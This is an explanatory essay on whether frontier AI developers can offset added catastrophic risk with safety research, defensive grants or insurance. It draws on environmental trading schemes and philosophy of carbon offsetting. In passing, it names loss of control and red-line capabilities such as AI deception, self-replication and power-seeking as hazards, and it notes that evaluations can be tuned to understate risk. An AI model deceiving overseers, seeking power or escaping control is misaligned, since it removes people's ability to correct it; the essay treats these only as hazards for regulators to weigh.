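# Compensatory offsets and their limits in risk regulation for frontier AI

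## What an offset is and what AI developers might offer as one

In risk regulation, an offset is a reduction in harm or risk that a person or firm counts against an increase they caused. For example, a builder who fills in a marsh might restore another one miles away, or a factory that starts up a new boiler might shut down an old one so that its total smoke stays level. The new harm still happens in both cases, and the argument for allowing it is that the reduction makes up for it.

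AI developers can make the same argument. A company that trains a more dangerous model might point to its spending on safety research, or to defensive tools it gives away, and claim that the world is no worse off on balance. Whether a regulator should accept the claim depends on two questions. The first is whether an offset can work, meaning that the reduction in risk happens and is large enough, and of the right kind, to make up for the increase. The second is when a rule should allow one. Even if an offset could work, there may be reason not to allow it, because regulators may be unable to check it or it may put the danger on people who never agreed to it.

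### Frontier AI and its main hazards

*Frontier AI* is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software, analyse data and do many other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. The report also distinguishes a hazard, which is an event or activity that could cause harm, from risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

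Four hazards are central to the debate. The first is that a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this hazard first in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The second is cyberattacks, in which a criminal group or hostile state could use a model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The third is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The fourth is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic is concerned that all the other threats could then develop very quickly.

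According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global. People can notice and correct a bad offset for smoke or lost marshland after it does some damage, but a bad offset for pandemic risk might leave no chance to correct it.

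### Mitigation at source, offsets and benefits

The developer of a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software can train it to refuse requests for attack code, put filters in front of it, and guard its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. These are examples of *mitigation at source*, which is any measure that lowers the risk of the activity itself. Anthropic has a package of such measures for chemical and biological weapons, called its ASL-3 protections after the third of its "AI Safety Levels". The package includes filters on the model, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

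The developer could also leave the model as it is and pay hospitals to repair their software. The model would be as capable of an attack as before, but an attack on a hospital would be less likely to succeed. The repairs are an *offset* if the developer counts this reduction against the risk that its model adds. If it paid for the same repairs and claimed nothing in return, they would be a gift. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, *defensive technologies*, for technologies that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it, which distinguishes them from mitigation at source.

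A *benefit* is a good that is not a risk reduction, such as cheap translation or a program that saves office workers an hour a day. Benefits can be very large, and a regulator may have reasons to weigh them. Anthropic, for example, commits to explaining whether benefits justify the risks it has identified. However, saving office workers time does not make a cyberattack less likely. The boundary is harder to draw in medicine. Someone who counts only deaths could treat a drug that AI helped discover as an offset to the risk of a biological attack, because the drug saves lives. The categories are easier to keep apart if an offset has to lower a risk that the rule in question exists to control, which makes the drug a benefit under a rule on dangerous AI capabilities.

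The *baseline* is the minimum requirement that an actor must meet whether or not it offers an offset, and a *baseline breach* is a failure to meet it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation at source. A developer that has met the baseline might offer an offset for its residual risk. If it has skipped a required safeguard and offers to fund research instead, it is asking for the offset to excuse a breach.

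*Marginal risk* is the risk that one developer's system adds, given the systems that others already offer. Arguing that rivals already sell something equally dangerous does not reduce any risk, so an argument from marginal risk is not an offset. The two are easily confused because both lead to a smaller number than the model's full risk. Five companies could each truthfully make that argument about the other four without lowering the total risk.

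### The vocabulary of trading

Environmental regulators have run trading programmes since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for offsets comes from that experience. *Apples for Oranges* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2001) uses wetlands in the United States as its main case. A builder who destroys a wetland can compensate by having another one restored. To compare the loss with the gain, the regulator needs a *currency*, a unit that measures both. Regulators mostly use acres, which are easy to count but don't capture a wetland's role in purifying water and holding back floods. Other currencies include tons of a pollutant and *expected deaths*, the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by the event's probability.

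A currency is only as good as the *fungibility* of what it measures, meaning the degree to which one unit of harm can replace another without losing what matters. One ton of carbon dioxide affects the climate in much the same way as any other. Wetlands are less alike, and Salzman and Ruhl point to differences in place, type and time. Place matters because of *locality*, meaning that a harm's importance depends on where and on whom it falls. A lost marsh may have protected a town from floods, while its replacement may be somewhere few people live.

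Trades can also produce a *hot spot*, a place or group where harm rises although total harm stays level or falls. Salzman and Ruhl give the example of a programme that lets refineries emit more of certain vapours in exchange for cuts in the same class of vapours from vehicles. Because a refinery releases in one place what vehicles would spread over a wide area, its neighbours can breathe worse air even when the regional total has not changed.

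Regulators can correct for a weak trade by setting a *trading ratio*, the number of units of reduction required for each unit of increase. A wetland programme might require four or five restored acres for every acre lost. Regulators can also require *additionality*, which means that the reduction would not have happened without the offset. If the landowner was going to restore the marsh anyway, the builder's payment adds no restored marsh. The *creditable reduction* is the part of a claimed reduction that a rule allows to count. Suppose a builder claims ten restored acres, but the landowner already had a legal duty to restore four of them. Only the other six acres are creditable, and at a ratio of three to one they make up for the loss of two.

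### What a frontier AI developer could offer

A developer could offer a regulator at least six kinds of measures as offsets. Developers already take some of these measures for other reasons, so the real cases below illustrate the measures but do not show that a company has claimed credit for them against a risk.

**Stronger safeguards on another hazard.** Suppose a new model is much better at biology, and its developer cannot make the biological safeguards fully reliable. The developer could offer to tighten its cyber safeguards well beyond the baseline. The tighter safeguards would count as mitigation at source when set against the cyber risk, but as an offset when set against the biological risk. Only the tightening beyond the baseline could earn credit, since the developer must meet the baseline anyway.

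**Published safety research.** Safety research builds knowledge that lowers later hazards (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A developer might publish a technique that makes it harder to strip the safeguards from *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the safety of such models among its research topics. The technique would mostly reduce risk from other companies' products, and only if those companies adopted it. The reduction would also come later, while the risk of the developer's new model begins when people start to use it.

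**Early access for defenders.** In April 2026 Anthropic gave launch partners including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. To the extent that a developer withholds a model from everyone else while defenders work, it mitigates risk at source. The repairs defenders make to their own software could serve as an offset.

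**Funding for public resilience.** *Resilience* is the ability of a society to absorb shocks and recover from them, for instance through vaccine stockpiles or offline backups of hospital records. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI that supports work on watermarks for AI-generated media and public education about risks. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press). OpenAI says the money will go to life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. The resilience grants come closest to an offset for the hazards of frontier AI, while cures for disease are a benefit under the definition above. A regulator who knew only the total could not tell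 how much the pledge would reduce risk.

**Insurance or payment.** A developer could buy a policy that pays hospitals if an attacker uses its model to shut down their computers. The payout would help the victims but would not by itself prevent the attack. Insurance can lower the risk indirectly if the insurer charges careless developers more or requires precautions before it will cover them, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sees considerable potential for this in the frontier AI industry. A lump sum paid into a compensation fund does not lower the risk unless somebody ties its size to the developer's conduct. Whether such a payment counts as an offset depends on whether money can undo the harm, and it cannot undo deaths.

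A developer might present the social benefits of its product as an offset, for example by offering free tutoring to every school in a country. This is the easiest offer for the public to see and probably the one that will come up most often in political argument, but it reduces none of the four hazards.

### How netting can approve what separate limits refuse

*Netting* means adding increases and reductions together and judging only the sum. US air pollution rules have allowed a form of it inside a single plant. The "bubble" that Salzman and Ruhl describe let a facility divide its emissions among its sources as it liked, as long as the total stayed under a limit.

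There is a serious case for considering total risk, because a regulator who watches a single hazard can easily miss damage done elsewhere. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies in which efforts to reduce one risk to health or the environment created new ones. The alternative to netting is a *risk cap*, a limit on one hazard that no reduction in another hazard can relax. A regulator can track the total and also cap each hazard, so the dispute is over whether an acceptable total should be enough on its own.

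The two approaches can lead to very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model adds one chance in a thousand each year of a biological attack that would kill 30,000 people, or 30 expected deaths a year. The developer also pays for repairs to hospital computers, which prevent ten cyberattacks a year that would have killed four patients each, or 40 deaths. The cap on added biological risk is 5 expected deaths a year.

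Netting: 30 − 40 = −10, so the regulator approves the model.  
Separate limits: 30 is more than 5, so the regulator refuses it.

Both of these opposite answers follow from the same figures. In the netting calculation, the regulator treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as interchangeable with a steady number of hospital deaths, and the people who would die in the attack as interchangeable with the patients who survive. Proposals for AI "red lines" lean towards separate limits, since they single out particular capabilities for preventive safeguards; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Under the cap in the example, the developer could still pay for the hospital repairs but could not use them to get permission for the biological risk.

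## When one harm can stand in for another

The regulator in that example could subtract hospital deaths from pandemic deaths only because it counted both in the same unit. Whether the subtraction means anything depends on what the unit leaves out. Salzman and Ruhl examine this problem in markets where firms trade permits to pollute, fish or build on habitat, and most of their analysis also applies to AI.

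### Marbles, currencies and trades

Suppose two people trade marbles. If the marbles are identical, the traders only need to count them. If the marbles differ in colour, they need to track that too. But if some are radioactive, a trade can be fair by number and colour and still leave one person with a dangerous pile. Number and colour then fail as a currency, even when counted correctly, because they don't measure radioactivity.

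A single trade can fail to match in type, place and time at once. The Los Angeles refineries that concentrated vapours on their neighbours, for instance, earned their credits by scrapping old cars. They may also have released more carcinogenic vapours than the cars did, and at different hours. *An Aye Aye for An Aye Aye* (Takacs, 2020) still sorts the units of biodiversity offsets by time, space and type.

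Salzman and Ruhl put a trading scheme to three tests, which they call currency adequacy, exchange adequacy and review adequacy.

*Currency adequacy* means that the unit of trade measures what the rule is meant to protect. Regulators almost always settle for a proxy, such as tons of sulphur in place of the damage from acid rain. A better currency for wetlands could combine acreage with the marsh's capacity to filter water and the number of people downstream. But builders want the cheapest unit the regulator will accept, and the regulator doesn't want trading to be so expensive that nobody does it. Salzman and Ruhl compare the result to Gresham's Law, under which bad money drives out good.

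Regulators of frontier AI could be tempted to use proxies for risk, such as dollars spent on safety research or the computing power used to train a model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes computing power as an increasingly limited proxy for AI risk. Companies cannot directly measure the probability of a biological attack, but they can measure some other properties of AI, which makes those easier to trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market to reward efficiency, and companies such as Google and Mistral AI have already published figures for their systems' emissions and water use.

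*Exchange adequacy* means that the trading rules make up for whatever the currency misses. A regulator can restrict who trades, where, when and at what ratio. Nitrogen from water treatment plants does more damage in some parts of Long Island Sound than in others, so planners proposed dividing the Sound into zones and setting trading ratios between them. A cruder currency needs tighter restrictions, which allow fewer trades.

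A fixed ratio can also go wrong when it differs from relative market prices. Salzman and Ruhl imagine a rule that treats one acre of habitat A as worth five acres of habitat B, in an area where an acre of A costs $10,000 and an acre of B costs $3,000. A builder who destroys five acres of B can replace them with five more for $15,000, or protect one acre of A for $10,000. Builders will choose A, so habitat B gradually disappears, even though each trade satisfies the ratio and the regulator wanted to keep both habitats.

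*Review adequacy* means that somebody can catch the bad trades that get through. The regulator can set general rules and let trades proceed, or examine each trade before approving it. Salzman and Ruhl favour individual review where the goods do not match well, because such trades resemble barter more than a commodity market. But individual review can reduce trading. In the early years of the "bubble" programme for air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required its own approval for every trade, and fewer than half as many trades went through as general state rules would have allowed.

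Individual review also depends on who does it. The builder wants a permit and has no reason to care about the quality of the replacement marsh. The agency has often staked its reputation on the trading programme and wants it to succeed. Members of the public, who would live with the result, usually see the deal only when it is nearly done. These problems would be severe for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies could offer trades and no two offers would be alike, so a regulator would have to barter over each one from the start.

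### Type: less cyber risk for more biological risk

Suppose a developer offers to halve the cyber risk from its model in return for permission to add some biological risk. Many cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths, so the regulator needs an exchange rate between the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. Its examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That threshold is reasonable for deciding which risks deserve attention, but it would be an absurd exchange rate, because it would value a death at $100,000 and let a company offset one by preventing a bank fraud of that size.

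Counting only deaths avoids the exchange rate but hides how much harder some risks are to reduce than others. Defensive AI has shown promise against cyberattacks, but *Small models, big threats* warns that designing and deploying a bioweapon with AI may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a population. If so, cyber risk is easier to reduce than biological risk. Developers who could offset biological risk with cyber safeguards would behave like the builders who always chose habitat A, and biological safeguards would fall behind even if every trade met the official ratio.

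Pollution regulators have mostly kept different types of harm separate. The United States runs separate trading programmes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and both Congress and the EPA have rejected trades between toxic pollutants. Such rules are under constant pressure to loosen because matching credits are scarce and expensive. *The hidden biodiversity risks of increasing flexibility in biodiversity offset trades* argues that looser rules undermine the goal of no net loss without high-quality governance. For AI, a like-for-like rule would let a developer offset biological risk with vaccine stockpiles but not with hospital software, though the vaccines would still have to reach the right people in time.

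Some AI harms may have no common unit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give economic losses, physical injuries, erosion of public trust and violations of rights as examples of harms that may seem incommensurable. They find that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject each risk separately and leave unclear how the risks add up. They consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, whereas netting assumes that it should not.

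### Place: who carries the added risk

Like the harm from carbon dioxide, the added risk of a pandemic may be global, since a virus released in one city could reach any other, but the benefit credited against that risk usually isn't. Repairs to hospital computers in Ohio protect patients in Ohio, while the biological risk also falls on people in countries where nobody repaired anything. Salzman and Ruhl point out that a trade creates winners and losers once the trading area is larger than the area of harm or benefit. The risk is also uneven, because people who live far from vaccines and intensive care are more likely to die in the same pandemic.

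Nobody can say in advance who would die in an engineered pandemic, so those people can't object beforehand the way people who live beside a refinery can object to a permit. The people exposed to cyber risk are somewhat easier to identify, and the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* singled out information technology, finance and national security as especially vulnerable sectors. Across the paper's 24 risks, though, they judged that vulnerability was spread widely among users and the public, while responsibility was concentrated among frontier developers and those who govern them.

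A regulator can still protect people it cannot name by considering the risk to a hypothetical person. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out a method that considers both the risk to society as a whole and the risk to the hypothetical people most exposed, including people outside the site. An AI regulator could do the same with a hypothetical person who has no access to a vaccine and lives in a country that gets none of the developer's repairs. If that person's risk rises sharply, the trade has produced a hot spot, regardless of the total risk worldwide.

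The harder problem may be getting a regulator to consider everyone an offset puts at risk. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty recounts their argument that officials easily ignore risks to people outside their jurisdiction, a problem Graham and Wiener call an "omitted voice". National regulators of frontier AI would face it in almost every trade involving biological risk. An offset rule has to count the risks to people abroad, whatever else a company owes them.

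### Time: a model now, safety research later

If a builder clears a mature forested wetland and plants seedlings elsewhere, there is less habitat for years, even if the new site is much larger. *The biodiversity bank cannot be a lending bank* (2010) argues that the delay can raise the risk of extinction and that the replacement may fail altogether. It recommends a savings bank, in which a developer would have to demonstrate gains before using them to offset losses. Wells (2026), in *Optimizing biodiversity offsetting for habitat succession and colonization dynamics*, still treats delay and uncertain recovery as obstacles to schemes that overlook long-term ecological change.

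Like the seedlings, safety research takes time to produce a benefit and may fail. Suppose a new model adds 30 expected deaths a year, and its developer funds research that will prevent 40 a year once it succeeds, in three years' time. By then the model has added 90 expected deaths. The research then prevents 10 more deaths a year than the model adds, so offsetting those 90 takes another nine years, or twelve in all. If the research has only a 50% chance of success, it prevents an expected 20 deaths a year, which is fewer than the model adds, so it never offsets the expected harm.

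This calculation may undervalue safety research, because a good technique can protect many later models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every model that follows. Over a long enough period, that could make research far more valuable than repairs to a particular set of computers. However, Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is, so a developer who claims credit for it today is asking the regulator to assume a figure.

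*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if developers replace their models twice as quickly. Researchers then have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety work before more capable ones arrive. A developer who releases a stronger model early and promises safety research in return may therefore shorten the time available for that research.

Under the savings-bank rule, a developer would get credit for research that has already produced a tested safeguard used by other companies, but not for a grant announced on the day of release. The rule is severe for a young field, because some research needs access to the models it is meant to make safer. A developer could partly solve this problem by giving researchers access to a model before its public release.

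### Why equal expected harm is not equal risk

Expected deaths would still be an imperfect way to compare harms that matched in type, place and time. An activity that kills exactly 100 people every year has the same expected annual deaths as one that has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody.

Steady activity: 1 × 100 = 100 expected deaths a year  
Rare disaster: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

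A rule that counts expected deaths treats 100 certain deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as interchangeable. But the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) is zero in the first case and about 995 deaths in the second. A health service that can cope with 100 deaths over a year may collapse under 10,000 in a month, and patients with unrelated illnesses would then die as well. If the estimate of 10,000 leaves out those patients, the expected number of deaths is too low.

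Mistakes are also much harder to detect in the second case. If the steady activity really kills 150 people a year, the error will show up quickly, but it probably won't if the true annual chance of disaster is 2% rather than 1%. Twenty years without a disaster has a probability of 82% at the lower figure and 67% at the higher one, so a clean record hardly distinguishes between them. A developer could therefore offer a steady credit against a rare disaster, and the trade could look sound for decades even if it was a bad one.

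Some safety criteria give extra weight to large accidents. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a report published by the Danish environmental authorities, gives limits of about one in 1,000 a year for accidents that kill up to one person, one in 100,000 for accidents that kill up to ten, and one in 10 million for disasters. Ten deaths are ten times the harm of one, but the permitted frequency is a hundred times lower, so the limit on expected deaths falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year.

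A reasonable objection to this is that a death in a disaster is no worse for the victim than a death alone, and a regulator who spends heavily on avoiding disasters may let more people die overall. Over a thousand years, the 1% gamble would produce about ten disasters and 100,000 deaths, the same total as the steady activity. I think the objection is strong for harms that a society can recover from.

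However, the averaging works only if there is always a next year. If the 1% annual risk is of an irreversible loss, such as human extinction, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An offset that saves 100 lives a year stops saving them once the loss occurs, and no later benefit can make up for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and treats such risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Developers also recognise irreversible harms as a category, and these are the harms for which a promise of later compensation is worth least. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's framework that concentrates on outcomes with potentially irreversible effects that are either immediate or beyond any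 feasible remedy.

Pricing mistakes also do more damage when harm is irreversible. Markets find prices by trial and error, and *The Costs of Creating Environmental Markets* calls the damage done while prices are still wrong "adjustment failure costs." These costs can be especially high for goods that cannot be repaired or have no close substitute.

This argument rules out offsetting an irreversible harm afterwards, or by reducing harms that people can recover from. It doesn't rule out every offset, though. If a developer first cut the existing chance of the same catastrophe by two percentage points and then raised it by one, everyone would be safer.

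### Uncertain credits against uncertain debits

Salzman and Ruhl found that trading programmes have seldom used risk itself as a currency. Risk is a poor measure of some goods, such as habitat, and a proper risk assessment can take months. The assessment also produces a range, whereas a trade needs a single figure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that single scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains. Loss of control has no relevant historical record from which to estimate a score.

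The earlier trade of 30 expected deaths against 40 looks different when both figures are ranges. Suppose the annual chance of a biological attack could be from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which gives 3 to 300 expected deaths, and the hospital repairs prevent between 15 and 70 deaths. A cautious regulator could credit the repairs with preventing only 15 deaths, the *lower confidence bound*, which the true reduction very probably exceeds.

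| What the regulator counts | Added deaths | Credited reduction | Net | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Best estimates | 30 | 40 | −10 | Approve |
| Lower bound for the repairs | 30 | 15 | +15 | Refuse |
| Lower bound after a trial narrows the range to 34–46 | 30 | 34 | −4 | Approve |
| The same, with the upper bound for the added risk | 300 | 34 | +266 | Refuse |

The lower bound works like a trading ratio that improves with evidence. Before the trial, the developer gets credit for saving 15 of the 40 lives it claims. Afterwards it gets credit for 34, although the best estimate hasn't changed, so it has a reason to pay for the trial. But better evidence about hospitals doesn't narrow the range of estimates for a biological attack. If the regulator is equally cautious about the added risk, the trade fails by a wide margin.

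The errors in a developer's two estimates are unlikely to be independent, because the same staff may produce both with the same tests. If the errors were independent and each bound had a 5% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong together only once in 400 cases, and using the worst end of both ranges might be excessive. But if weak testers miss 10 deaths from biological risks and also credit a cyber safeguard with saving 10 lives that it won't, the net figure is 20 deaths too low. Shared errors can also cancel. An exaggerated count of hostile groups, for example, would inflate both the danger and the value of the defences. A regulator needs to know which assumptions the two estimates share before it can tell whether subtraction makes the error smaller or larger.

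Developers also have an incentive to choose the estimate that favors them most. Suppose five analysts honestly estimate a reduction whose true size is 40, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the five estimates will be about 52 on average, so a developer who submits it inflates its credit by about 30% on average. AI evaluations leave plenty of room to select favorable results, since Ziosi and colleagues report that results can change with small differences in prompting and implementation. Testers can also make the added risk look smaller by giving the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than real attackers would have.

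The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover the limits of testing, later improvements in the model, and failures of its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. Counting only a lower bound on the benefit offered as an offset applies the same idea, but it gives little protection if the developer can choose how the bound is calculated.

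### The cost of refusing to compare

Graham and Wiener give good reasons for regulators to sometimes compare one harm with another. They distinguish the *target risk*, which a rule is supposed to reduce, from the *countervailing risks* that the rule creates. A countervailing risk can be of the same type as the target risk or a different type, and it can fall on the same people or on others. They use "risk offset" for a side effect that cancels part of a rule's benefit, which is nearly the opposite of what "offset" means in this report.

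In one case study, fuel economy rules led manufacturers to build smaller cars, which raised drivers' risk of dying in crashes. Less chlorine in drinking water would lower the risk of cancer, but the resulting increase in waterborne disease would probably outweigh the gain. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic chemicals, but the cancer risk is tiny compared with the likely reduction in heart disease. These conclusions depend on treating cancer, infection and heart disease as comparable harms.

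Esty argues that a regulator who refuses to weigh risks openly ends up weighing them anyway, under the influence of public fear and lobbying. He points to the outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the much weaker reaction to coal smoke, despite its well-documented harm to air quality. Wiener argues more broadly that decisions affect many risks at once, while people tend to focus on one. His 1998 article, *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, takes "iatrogenic" from medicine, where it describes harm caused by treatment. Similarly, a regulator who blocks a frontier AI model because of its biological risk may also keep it from defenders who would have used it to repair hospital software.

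A common unit can also save lives when budgets are limited. In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi argues that governments should equalise the cost per life saved across policy areas. If one programme spends $50 million to save a life and another could save one for $5 million, moving money to the second saves more people. Viscusi adds that this would help minorities whom politically driven policies now disadvantage. Established risk management has a principle, "globally at least equivalent", that can permit a risk if the organisation has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere.

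Graham and Wiener suspect that risks seem incomparable mainly because the methods for comparing them are poor, and that better methods will make the idea of a "net risk" more meaningful. They may be right, but for now a rough unit is much better suited to ranking hazards than to trading one against another. Esty describes a "soft" form of risk analysis that informs a decision without replacing it. A regulator can use it to decide which hazard its staff should test first. If one hazard is a hundred times larger than another, a tenfold error in either estimate doesn't change their order. But the trade that accepts 30 deaths in return for repairs that save 40 people has no net benefit if the repairs save a quarter fewer people than the developer claimed.

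## Whether compensation makes it acceptable to put people at risk

Suppose the estimates in that trade were right, and a developer added 30 expected deaths a year while preventing 40. Fewer people would die, but most of those who died would be different people, and those newly at risk could fairly ask why a benefit to someone else justifies endangering them. Philosophers have examined this question most closely for greenhouse gases, because travellers can already pay to offset the emissions from a flight.

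### Offsetting as a way of doing no harm

Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, distinguishes a general duty to make the world better, which people owe to nobody in particular, from duties of justice, which they owe to specific people. The duty not to harm is a duty of justice. A surgeon who kills a visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients does more good than harm, but still wrongs the visitor.

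Broome argues that emissions are unjust in the same way. By a rough calculation, someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her life, and this will shorten other people's lives by some months in total. She could try to compensate them, and one economist's estimate implied that $7.40 per tonne, invested at 5.5%, would be enough. But she can't find her victims, who are scattered across the world and over centuries, and nobody knows how much harm a tonne does.

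Offsetting avoids both problems because she only has to measure amounts of gas. If she has a tonne removed from the air for every tonne she adds, she doesn't change the climate, so her emissions harm nobody and she owes nobody compensation. That is why Broome says offsetting is "not a sort of compensation". He admits that the money would do more good if she gave it to a tuberculosis charity, but then her emissions would still harm people.

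Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the idea that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to never emitting. That idea would let an average American pay $210 and go on emitting more than 14 metric tons a year without guilt. Broome's argument also assumes that the offset works, which he concedes is hard to verify, and that one ton of carbon dioxide is interchangeable with another. A dangerous AI model doesn't add to a common stock of danger that hospital repairs could reduce, so a developer offering such repairs can't claim to have done no harm in Broome's sense.

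### Removing a risk or stopping someone else's

The offsets that Broome thinks most practical, such as wind farms and efficient cooking stoves, work by getting other people to emit less. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) ask when a person's risky action becomes permissible because that person also reduces risk. They conclude that removing gas from the air, which they call *sequestering*, can make the action permissible, but that preventing other people's emissions, which they call *forestalling*, generally cannot.

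They give the example of a man whose boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, which will cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. If he also runs a machine that extracts 100 units, the townspeople are no worse off than if he had stayed at home, and the trip seems permissible. But if the town had already paid him to extract those 100 units, he can't also count that extraction as an offset for his trip. An offset rule applies the same principle when it gives a builder no credit for restoration that a landowner already had to do.

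Now suppose there is no machine, and the man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally dirty boat trip, then goes boating himself. The river is as clean as it would have been if the man had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly. They would compare the result with a river on which neither the man nor Ned goes boating. A developer who paid a rival to shelve a dangerous model, then released an equally dangerous one, would be in the same position.

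In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), Berkey agrees about Ned but thinks the rule goes too far. He imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin. The boater can extract 100 units for $100, pay Ned $50 to stay at home, or pay Ned and spend another $50 extracting 50 units.

| What the boater pays for | Units left in the river | Barry and Cullity | Berkey |
|---|---:|---|---|
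| Extraction only, $100 | 1,100 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Ned only, $50 | 1,100 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ned and extraction, $100 | 1,050 | Wrong | Permissible |

The townspeople would prefer the last option, which Barry and Cullity's rule forbids. Berkey proposes that the boater should have to spend at least what full extraction would cost, in whatever way lowers the risk most. The boater then can't profit from Ned's bad intentions, and the town isn't made worse off for the sake of principle.

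Berkey's rule is more attractive as a guide to spending, but it may be no easier for AI developers to satisfy. He agrees that the boater must stay home if extraction is impossible. A developer that publishes the weights of a model capable of helping with biological weapons can't retrieve the copies, and it is unclear what would count as extracting that danger.

### When the offset protects different people

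In a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity add a boater called Greg, who pollutes one river and runs his extractor in another. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but people on the first river are more likely to get cancer. Barry and Cullity doubt that Greg can justify this to them by pointing to the lower risk for people on the second river.

The developer who pays for hospital repairs resembles Greg. Suppose the added biological risk falls evenly on 8 billion people, while the repairs protect only a country of 330 million. Everyone's annual risk of dying in an engineered pandemic rises by about 4 in a billion. The repairs lower the annual risk of death for people in the protected country by about 121 in a billion, which far outweighs the added risk. Everyone else gets only the added risk, and nearly 29 of the 30 expected deaths would be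 among them.

An aggregative moral view adds up all the gains and losses, so it favours the trade. Its defenders can point out that people who didn't know which country they would live in would choose the trade, because it lowers their overall chance of dying. Governments rely on a similar argument whenever they compare policies by lives saved.

The view that only the total number of expected deaths matters permits far more than most supporters of offsets want. Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that a malaria charity can save a life for $3,000 to $5,000. If only the total mattered, a developer could make up for 30 expected deaths a year by giving such a charity at most $150,000 a year, without repairing any hospital computers or funding any safety research.

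An aggregative view may not even favour the trade when there are more than two options. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* gives the example of Jeff, who eats meat and donates an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. On one version of the view, Jeff must do the best he can, which is to donate and give up meat. On another, his options are judged by what he would actually do, and he wouldn't donate if he gave up meat. His offset is acceptable only on the second version, because he is unwilling to do better. A regulator with the power to require both the safeguard and the repairs doesn't have to take a developer's unwillingness as given.

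Stefánsson argues against Broome from a rights-based view, on which each person has a claim not to suffer harm. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that emitting greenhouse gas in one place and removing it in another will alter which storms form and whom they hit. Some people will therefore suffer harm they would have escaped had the traveller stayed at home, and the offset will mostly help others. If a duty of justice is owed to specific people, helping someone else doesn't fulfil it.

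Barry and Cullity reply with the example of a lottery in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls from a bag, and the person with that number suffers some harm. If a bystander shakes the bag first, there is a 99% probability that a different person suffers, but nobody's chance of suffering changes. They think emitting and sequestering is like shaking the bag, because it changes who gets hurt without worsening anyone's *prospect*, meaning the harms a person might suffer and how likely each one is on the available evidence. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing probably also changes who has accidents later, because it alters the timing of many journeys.

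Delay complicates the analogy because the offset usually takes effect after the emission. Barry and Cullity calculate that if gas stays in the air for 1,000 years and the offset comes a year late, about a thousandth of the expected harm remains, which reduces Broome's estimate of six months of lost life to about four hours. The same delay would matter much more for an AI model whose risk begins on release and lasts only a few years.

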